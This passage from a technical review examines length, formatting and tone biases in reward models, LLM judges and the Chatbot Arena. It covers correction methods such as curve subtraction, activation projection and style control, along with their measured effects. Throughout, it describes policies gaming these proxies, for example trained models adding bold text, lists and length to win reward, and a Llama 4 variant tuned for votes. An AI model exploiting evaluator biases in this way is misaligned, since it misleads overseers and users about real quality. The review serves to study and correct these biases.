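Huang and colleagues (2025) leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores. They collect scores for many answers, fit a smooth curve f to the relation between score and length, and subtract it:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − γ × f(L(y))

Setting γ to 1 removes the whole curve f. The method needs no retraining, and because f can bend, it avoids the problem with a linear length penalty. However, it assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, which the previous section gave good reasons to doubt.

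The original results were still good, as Lamparth and colleagues summarise them. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by an average of 2.9 points across 33 models. DPO with the corrected rewards raised length-controlled win rates by roughly 7 to 9.5 points.

Zhao and colleagues instead use their fitted curve during training. Their method, FiMi-RM, trains the reward model to produce scores that don't correlate with the curve. Length-controlled win rates rose and answers got shorter in all seven of their settings, which included best-of-N, DPO and GRPO. Accuracy changed by less than a point. They reported no error bars.

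### Removing a direction from the activations

A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its activation vector h, and its last layer then turns h into a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in this space that carries length. They average h over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to a vector p of length one. Then they remove whatever part of h points along p:

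h′ = h − (p·h) p

The last layer scores h′ in place of h. As with the fitted curve, the reward model needs no retraining.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school arithmetic, where an answer can grow longer without becoming wrong. A Llama model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. The researchers checked how often the reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model whose scores depended only on correctness would do equally well with the short and expanded versions of the correct solution.

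| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, and its 83.7% score came almost entirely from preferring longer answers. The four newer models have the opposite bias and too often prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. The AllenAI model's score fell 25 points when the correct answer got longer. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

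On RewardBench 2, which covers a much wider range of prompts, the scores of all four reward models still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A newer reward model can therefore penalise length in arithmetic answers but reward it in essays. A correction for arithmetic could easily worsen the length bias on other prompts, and for the AllenAI model the projection raised the RewardBench 2 correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

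Otherwise the projection did well. For the older model, the RewardBench 2 correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The projection depends on a single direction capturing length, which isn't always the case. After Fein and colleagues removed one direction from the smallest Skywork model, a simple classifier could still separate verbose from concise answers fairly well.

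### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Researchers usually check a length control by correlating reward with length across answers pooled from many prompts, but a policy only ever chooses among answers to the same prompt.

Suppose one prompt has answers of 20 and 40 tokens, both with a reward of 1, and another has answers of 300 and 320 tokens, both with a reward of 4. The reward model gives both answers to a prompt the same reward, whatever their length. But length and reward are almost perfectly correlated across all four answers, because the prompt with longer answers gets higher rewards. The best straight line through the four points rises by about 0.011 per token. Subtracting this line from the rewards brings the pooled correlation to zero, but it also puts the shorter answer to each prompt ahead by about 0.21, which creates a preference for brevity that the reward model didn't have.

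Fein and colleagues re-tested Huang and colleagues' curve-subtraction method using best-of-64. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 held-out AlpacaEval prompts, and each of five reward models picked the best one. Across the reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the method had worked by the usual check. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

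| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After subtracting the curve | After projection | Win rate, curve | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
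| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The change in sign matters more than the small rise from 0.103 to 0.116. Before the correction, four of the five reward models mildly favoured longer answers to the same prompt, and afterwards four favoured shorter ones. The exception is the older model, which started with the strongest within-prompt preference for length, so subtracting a curve that rises with length moved it closer to neutral.

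The length-adjusted win rates compare each corrected model's choices with the uncorrected model's. Subtracting the curve made little difference to the win rates.

On arithmetic problems the error had the opposite sign. Subtracting the curve left all five reward models favouring longer answers, and the average within-prompt correlation with length grew in magnitude from 0.076 to 0.096. This may be because hard problems get longer solutions that are more often wrong, so the pooled curve slopes down and subtracting it rewards length. With the AllenAI model, the share of selected answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

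The projection method brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for every reward model on AlpacaEval, perhaps because Fein and colleagues built its direction from long and short answers to the same prompts. Even so, the AllenAI model's win rate fell to 46.2%.

There are reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers that report it, and one of the two methods is their own. They fixed γ at 1 for the curve method instead of tuning it for each reward model. Picking the best of 64 answers also only roughly approximates training. The gains from DPO that Huang and colleagues reported may well be real for their models and data. But no one could have detected the reversed signs from the pooled figure of 0.037.

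### What stays in the reward

Even a perfect length control would leave the rest of the reward in place. Lamparth and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features plus a remainder:

r = g₁ × length + g₂ × (another feature) + … + remainder

where the weights come from the best linear fit on a fixed set of answers. Subtracting g₁ × length brings the weight on length to zero and leaves every other weight on those answers exactly as it was. If a bulleted list added 0.3 to the reward before, it still adds 0.3, and with β at 0.1 it still multiplies an answer's odds by about 20.

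The fixed penalty and the fitted curve both subtract an amount that depends only on length, so the gap in reward between two answers of the same length does not change. The same holds for the ideal R-DPO policy. A length penalty reduces the net reward for features that take extra words, such as caveats. Bold text and a firmer tone add almost no length, so they keep nearly all of their reward.

SimPO divides a response's log-probability under the policy by the response's length, but it doesn't adjust for any other feature. The preference pairs it learns from still reflect whatever else made raters choose one answer over another.

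Methods that retrain the reward model are less predictable, since the other weights can change too. Balancing changes which pairs the model learns from, and could strengthen or weaken its reward for lists or flattery depending on which pairs remain. The small model in *Loose lips sink ships* might absorb some crude formatting cues along with length, but nothing in its training ensures that. ALBM is designed to keep some of the reward for length, along with everything else. The projection removes whatever lies along its direction, which may include some thoroughness, and keeps the rest. Fein and colleagues had to build separate directions for hedging and for the position of an answer in a list.

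In practice, ODIN's quality head contains anything that helps explain the raters' choices and doesn't correlate with length across a batch, though its designers named it for the quality they hoped it would contain. *ODIN* warns in its abstract that a "well-formatted, verbose but less helpful" answer can fool both people and language models, but the loss only addresses verbosity.

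## Scoring rules that adjust for length and style

Judges of finished models also favour long answers, so researchers have corrected the scores they use to compare models. The formulas resemble those in the previous section, but they adjust the scores of answers already written, whereas a length control in training changes what the policy writes.

Errors in scoring individual answers also matter less in AlpacaEval than in training. AlpacaEval reports a single average per model, so overrating one answer and underrating another may cancel out. In training, such errors don't cancel, because the exponential reweighting moves the policy towards whichever answers the reward overrates.

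### A length term in AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced the length-controlled win rate mentioned in the previous section. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and also acts as judge. Nobody outside OpenAI could retrain that judge to ignore length, so they fitted a logistic regression to its verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction term)

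As before, σ turns a number into a probability. The model term is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In the middle term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ, which is separate for each model, measures how much that model's chance of winning depends on length. The tanh function levels off, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred.

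The win rate at equal length is the average predicted probability over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero and the other two terms unchanged. Suppose that for one instruction the other two terms add up to −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. Without the length term, it is 40%.

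Adjusting for length changed the leaderboard a lot. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral model tuned with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. Open models that had gone through RLHF fell the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

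Correcting AlpacaEval's scores for length brought its ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two rankings, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could still explain the improvement (p = 0.07). The Arena's ranking had no length adjustment at the time, and its voters probably liked long answers too. If the improvement is real, GPT-4's preference for length was presumably stronger than theirs. But agreement with a ranking that probably has its own length bias can't show that the corrected scores are free of one.

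### How far length still moves the score

Dubois and colleagues also asked models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible, and scored the results both ways.

| Model | Concise, raw → length-controlled | Standard, raw → length-controlled | Detailed, raw → length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
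| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo's swing shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's nearly vanished. The standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the average score, fell from about 25% to 10%. For the older GPT-4, though, the swing fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and its relative spread fell largely because its win rates rose. Odds are a fairer comparison at such low win rates, and asking for detail instead of brevity multiplied this model's odds of winning by 2.9 before the correction and 1.9 after.

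Some of the score gap that remains after length correction may reflect a real difference in quality. A model that tries to be brief can leave out useful content, and the correction shouldn't make up for that omission. These tests can't separate that loss of quality from a failure of the regression.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained to obey word limits, under different limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. That six-point range is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet on Dubois and colleagues' leaderboard. A developer could therefore raise a model's length-controlled ranking just by finding the answer length that scores best.

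The paper's alternative is to put a length limit in the prompt. For each instruction, the limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer becomes the opponent. Any answer over the limit loses automatically. Under this rule, Llama 3 70B won 38.5% of the time and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo won 29.2%, largely because GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of the prompts. Length-controlled win rate reversed the order, with GPT-4 Turbo ahead 55.0% to 34.4%. Both rules are sensible ways to control for length, but the word-limit rule also tests whether a model obeys the limit.

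Selectively shortening answers can inflate the length-controlled win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, sparing those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted good results at equal length. They then added a mild penalty on φ, so that the model term accounts for poor performance before the length term does, and the length-controlled rate fell to 12.2%. By the same logic, a model that pads every answer equally may keep part of its advantage in the model term. Researchers have also obtained high scores on automatic benchmarks of this kind with a fixed, uninformative answer.

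### Length and Markdown in the Chatbot Arena

The Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each language model has a strength b. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds four features to that formula. (LMSYS is the research group that ran the Arena at the time.)

P(A beats B) = σ(b(A) − b(B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

The features z compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of Markdown lists, headers and bold phrases. Each z is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then normalised. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The style-controlled rating is b from this larger regression. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, each weight g is the same for every model.

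Because the formula divides by the sum, it makes the same deduction for one bold phrase as for thirty if the rival answer has no bold text, since the ratio is 1 in both cases.

LMSYS published the weights for three versions of the regression:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
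| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong rival's wins 56.2% of the time. The win rate is 50.8% with one extra unit of lists and 51.8% with an extra unit of all three kinds of formatting together. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, the extra length adds about 43 points and all the formatting adds about 13.

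Formatting looks almost three times as important when length is left out of the regression. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight on lists picks up some of the preference for length. Adding formatting to the regression lowers the weight on length only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.249. Among these voters, at least, formatting had a much weaker effect than length. Formatting may also be much easier to change, but the weights don't measure that.

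The adjustment still separated models that had looked alike. Five models shared sixth place before it:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
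| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Small models with a polished style fell in the rankings, and two of Anthropic's models rose. When only hard prompts were counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and GPT-4o-mini dropped from fourth to eleventh.

Controlling for Markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone, even though length has the larger weight. One reason is that the Markdown-only weights include some of the effect of length. Another is that the change in a model's rating is the weight multiplied by how far the model's habits differ from its rivals', so a small weight can matter for a model that formats much more or much less than the others.

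### Tone and emojis

Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended style control after noticing that newer models in the Arena sounded more emotional. They added an emoji count and a tone label. A Gemini model assigned the label, from very negative to very positive, using only the chatbot's replies.

| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
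| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

When the regression included tone, emojis had almost no effect. An enthusiastic tone helped a little, with a weight about equal to the weight for headers and an eighth of the weight for length. Adding length and formatting to the regression reduced the weights for neutral and positive answers by about 44% and the weight for very positive answers by about a third, so cheerful answers had been winning partly because of their length or layout.

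The differences look larger in the raw win rates, which don't control for length, formatting or model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

After the adjustment, Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose. An experimental Llama 4 model also fell. Meta had customised that model for human preference, according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) quotes. These changes don't measure flattery directly, because the labelling model was told to ignore the user's messages and so couldn't distinguish deserved encouragement from empty praise.

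### Which adjustments apply today

Arena, now a company, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The text ranking was style-controlled by default in October 2026, according to the *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, a tracking site.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search ranking went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry by default, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. The 2024 weights may therefore not carry over to other kinds of task.

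Chen, Chiang and colleagues had planned to add sentiment control to every category, but the changelog, which starts in July 2025, contains no entry for it. It records two other corrections from May 2026, after Arena began turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias, but this method can correct the ratings only for biases that someone has noticed and measured.

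Other leaderboards have adopted the method but adjust for different features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Length still influenced votes a year after the Arena introduced its correction.

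### Why a coefficient is not a causal effect

The regression weight on length summarises how length was related to winning. It would equal the effect of adding words to an answer only if nothing else voters cared about still varied with length after the regression had accounted for the models and the other features.

Raters who want completeness can look just like raters who want length (see the first section). If Arena voters want completeness, the adjusted ratings will take away credit that a thorough model has earned. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make answers both longer and more often correct.

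Adding length to the regression reduced the weight on lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so omitting one feature can substantially change the weight on another. If someone could measure correctness in every Arena battle and add that too, the weight on length might fall just as far or barely move. It could even rise if models wrote their longest answers to the problems they got wrong.

The choice of prompts also complicates estimates of length's effect. When one model always writes longer answers than another, the regression can't easily separate the effect of length from a difference in strength. The estimate must therefore rely mostly on battles where the usual length gap between two models widened or narrowed, and the users in those battles may well have wanted more detail, or less.

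Scale AI found that its users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought, but also allows for causes that the regression missed. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh. But on difficult prompts, Claude models with this extended reasoning did better than the same models without it. Some of the extra loading time therefore went into producing better answers, and adjusting for time can remove credit for that improvement.

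Lamparth and colleagues make the same point about the reward corrections in the previous section, which also rest on an association, not a causal estimate. Researchers could estimate each effect more cleanly by changing one feature at a time, for example by showing randomly chosen voters the same answer with and without its bold text. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown.

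### How a score shapes training

Developers use leaderboard scores to choose between training methods, settings and finished models, although the scores don't supply a gradient for training. Choosing this way is a slow form of best-of-N that selects among whole models instead of answers.

Arena's rules make this easy. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer may test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and privately receives their scores, along with conversation data to help improve its models. Users' votes can influence which models move forward, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

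If a developer tests ten equally good variants whose measured scores differ only by random error, the top score will overstate that variant's true rating by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Arena addresses this kind of luck by marking such a score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after the release. New votes won't help if the variant won because it sounds friendlier, since the new voters will like that too. Style control would stop the developer from gaining much by picking the wordiest variant, but its ordinary version has no term for tone.

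It is harder to establish how much of this happens in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies with proprietary models tend to reach higher Arena scores, and that these scores appear to rise with the number of models a company releases. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would differences in funding, since a rich company can afford both more models and better ones.

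Researchers select in this way too. They judged several of the length controls in the previous section by length-controlled win rates, and anyone who tunes a penalty to raise that number also selects for any other feature that makes GPT-4 more likely to pick an answer. *Style Outweighs Substance* notes that researchers often rely on language-model judges to show that a new preference-training method works, but finds that those judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

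## Formatting: lists, bold text and emojis

A policy can put a phrase in bold without any more information about the subject, and it can add lists, headers and emojis almost as easily. These are proxy features whenever they raise the reward without helping the reader.

Formatting is hard to separate from length, because formatted answers are usually longer. In *RM-Bench* (2024), Liu, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown from its own answers without changing the content. The correct answers shrank by 17% in chat, 31% in mathematics and 55% on safety questions. Markdown symbols can't make up half of an answer, so GPT-4o must have cut some of the text too. As an earlier section noted, a length control leaves nearly all of the reward for bold text in place.

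### The same text with and without formatting

The most thorough study of these features is *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues. It covers length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". Three of its authors, including ODIN's lead author, Lichang Chen, had also worked on that method, which uses separate reward heads for length and quality.

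Zhang and colleagues first looked at existing comparisons. In about 50,000 votes from the Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, against 4.5% of the others. The figures were 38.8% and 31.7% for lists, and 0.7% and 0.6% for emojis. The preferred answers were also 20% longer, so these gaps don't show that voters wanted the formatting itself. When GPT-4 was the judge, on AlpacaEval, the gap for bold text was much wider, at 42.8% against 16.8%. But GPT-4 also wrote one of the two answers in every comparison there, and it beats most models, so part of that gap may reflect how often GPT-4 uses bold text.

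They then isolated each formatting feature by removing it from answers that had it and keeping everything else the same, which gave 200 pairs per feature. A judge that ignores formatting should pick the formatted version about half the time. The table gives the actual rates, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | "Sure" opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
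| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX 8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

All six judges favoured bold text but disagreed about almost everything else. FsfairX picked the version with emojis only 15% of the time, so training on it would reward a policy for dropping them, whereas training on Skywork-Critic's verdicts would reward adding them.

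These rates measure how consistent a preference is, which is not the same as how strong it is. A reward model that gives bold text an extra 0.01 every time would score 100% here, and a policy would hardly respond to it. GPT-4 could declare ties, and for lists it did so in 53% of the pairs. It chose the list in 44.5% and the plain version in only 2.5%. (Those counts work out at 71%, not the 75.8% in the main results.)

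Formatting can also outweigh content. In one example, GPT-4 picked a more rigorous solution to a trigonometry problem over a simpler one, but picked the simpler one when it had bold text.

### Where readers do want lists

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people similar matched pairs for lists, which Zhang and colleagues had not done. They took 100 single-sentence questions from the Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each, once with a list and once without. They used rewrites for both versions so that traces of rewriting wouldn't distinguish them. Three people then judged each pair.

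Preference models picked the list 89.5% of the time, but people picked it about as often as the reward models did, so the high rate alone does not show a serious bias. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of these pairs, compared with more than half for vague wording and jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model to reject lists, the disagreement rose to 17%, a slight overcorrection.

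Readers often want a list in answer to a short factual question, because it separates items they will look up one at a time, such as the steps of a recipe or the benefits of exercise. Lists work less well for arguments, because an argument's sentences depend on one another and bullet points drop the words that connect them. Bharadwaj and colleagues also warn that too many lists make writing formulaic.

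We can't tell from the 100 questions where the boundary lies. The raters also had instructions to pay close attention to formatting, which may have raised the figure for people. In ordinary preference data, which doesn't isolate the effect of lists, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time. People may also choose a list without understanding it better, and this study didn't measure understanding.

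### A few hundred pairs are enough

A reward model can learn to favour formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and removed the pairs containing the formatting feature they were studying. They then added pairs that differed only in that feature, always labelling the formatted version as better, and trained a reward model on the combined data.

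| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Picks bold | Picks list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | – | 79.5% |

The added pairs made the preference unusually easy to learn, because their answers differed in only one way, where ordinary answers differ in dozens, and no remaining pair contradicted them. The experiment therefore shows how easily a reward model picks up such a preference, rather than how strong the preference is in real datasets. But when Zhang and colleagues left the formatted answers in and made no correction, the reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

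Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data and brought the preferences for both close to 50%, but accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues did better by adapting ODIN's two heads to count bold words and list items instead of tokens. Many training batches contained no bold text, which made the correlation term unstable, so they skipped that term in those batches. The reward model then picked bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0%, with 72.8% accuracy on the harder chat questions. They used the corrected reward model to rank existing language models and did not report training a policy on it.

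### From the reward model to the policy

They trained policies on the biased reward models, beginning with best-of-N, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and a reward model trained on added pairs of both kinds. As N grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

That rise is modest. If bold text alone decided the choice, and every prompt had the same chance of producing it, best-of-4 would already have reached 89%. Other features evidently affected the reward model's scores too. Many prompts probably also produce bold text in every sample or in none, so selection can't change how often it appears for those prompts.

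DPO on the same starting model increased both bold text and lists with all four reward models tested, including the one trained without any formatted answers, which had picked the list in only 51.0% of matched pairs. Under the covariance formula in the first section, this can happen if lists tend to appear in answers that the reward model scores highly for other reasons.

They also started from a version of Llama 3 that had been through instruction tuning but not RLHF and almost never used bold text.

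| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

One round of DPO learned from the starting model's answers, which contained little bold text. With three rounds, each round's policy wrote the answers for the next, so if bold text became slightly more common in one round, the next had more bolded answers for the reward model to favour. PPO samples from the current policy throughout training, so the same increase can build up. A reward model's preference for a rare feature can therefore look harmless in a short experiment.

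The length-controlled win rate more than tripled, while scores on mathematics and coding barely changed. Some of the increase is surely real improvement, since the reward model had also learned from ordinary preferences about quality. But GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and in the matched pairs it had chosen the bold version outright 80% of the time, an advantage that adjusting for length does not remove.

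### When the worse answer looks better

RM-Bench tests whether style can make a reward model choose a wrong answer. It pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of more than 1,300 prompts. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and each has three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In the Hard comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

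The reward model with the best average score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 46.6% of the Hard comparisons right, slightly worse than guessing. It got 74.7% right when the two answers had the same style, and 89.0% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style. On Hard mathematics comparisons, it got 28.4% right.

These figures reflect length as well as formatting, because in two of the three kinds of Hard comparison the correct answer is the short one, which in chat means about 40 tokens against more than 400. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied the fitted length curve of Huang and colleagues to FsfairX. This correction for length alone turned the model's preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones. Its Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, while its accuracy on the Easy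 comparisons, where the correct answer has the richer style, fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. The average didn't change.

Huang and colleagues tried the same idea on formatting in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), fitting the curve to the number of headers, lists and bold phrases instead of to length. Nearly all the reward models improved, but by less than they had with length.

The best reward models now score far above 46.6%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 93.5% on the Hard comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 million preference pairs, though the paper's smallest model scored only 54.8%. Models trained on older data can still score poorly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the earlier Skywork preferences, and it scored 42.4%.

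### A preference for one kind of document

Format can also mean the kind of document. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues noticed that RLHF made their models drift towards one format whatever the user had asked for. In one example, the user asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, but the reward model scored a technology article on the same theme higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15).

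Their explanation starts with the fact that preference pairs only constrain the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt. If every answer to "write a technology article" is a technology article, the reward model can give all of them a high score without making its predictions any worse. Because its input includes both the prompt and the answer, it may link the high score to the features of a technology article rather than to the request for one. The error only appears when the policy writes an article for someone who wanted an advertisement.

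To correct this, Wang and colleagues train an extra output that reads only the prompt and predicts the average reward for answers to it. They subtract this prediction from the reward, and they add a training term that pulls the rewards for answers to different prompts towards the predictions. The subtraction can't change how the answers to a prompt rank, so any change must come from the added term. With that term, the advertisement did rank first.

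They also combined the correction with ODIN's length control. The resulting policy scored higher than the ODIN policy on three of four benchmarks, but the benchmarks don't measure how often either policy wrote the wrong kind of document.

### Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes both Meta's announcement, which attributes the score to an "experimental chat version", and a statement from the Arena. The Arena said the entry was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a model customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta should have made that clearer. The Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and said it would add the public version to the ranking.

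The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes its answers as expressive and full of emojis, a style that users didn't find in the public release. The experimental version fell to fifth with style control on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. AI News reports that the public version later placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

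The fall from second to fifth reflects length and Markdown together. It tells us nothing about the emojis, which style control didn't count.

This episode is good evidence that tuning a model for votes can raise its rank far above that of the version people can download. It doesn't show what a length control does, or that a developer turned to charm because length had stopped helping. Length still helped, because the main ranking gave long answers full credit and readers had to switch on style control. Meta's statement also doesn't explain how the company trained the experimental version.

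### Formatting in policies trained with a length control

Testing whether exploits move from length to formatting requires two policies that differ only in whether their training controlled for length, and a count of the formatting in each policy's outputs. Shinoda and colleagues report such a comparison, although their main interest was a different method.

They trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO. For each prompt, a reward model scored five answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became a preference pair. They did this with two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, using the original rewards, the rewards minus a fixed penalty per character, and the rewards minus a fitted length curve. The table gives averages per answer on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn test conversations. Each bold phrase has two markers, one at each end. The last column is the average number of markers divided by the average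 length.

| Policy | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers | Bold markers per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,323 | 7.8 | 0.42 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| GRM, no length control | 1,538 | 8.6 | 0.50 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,194 | 7.6 | 0.66 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
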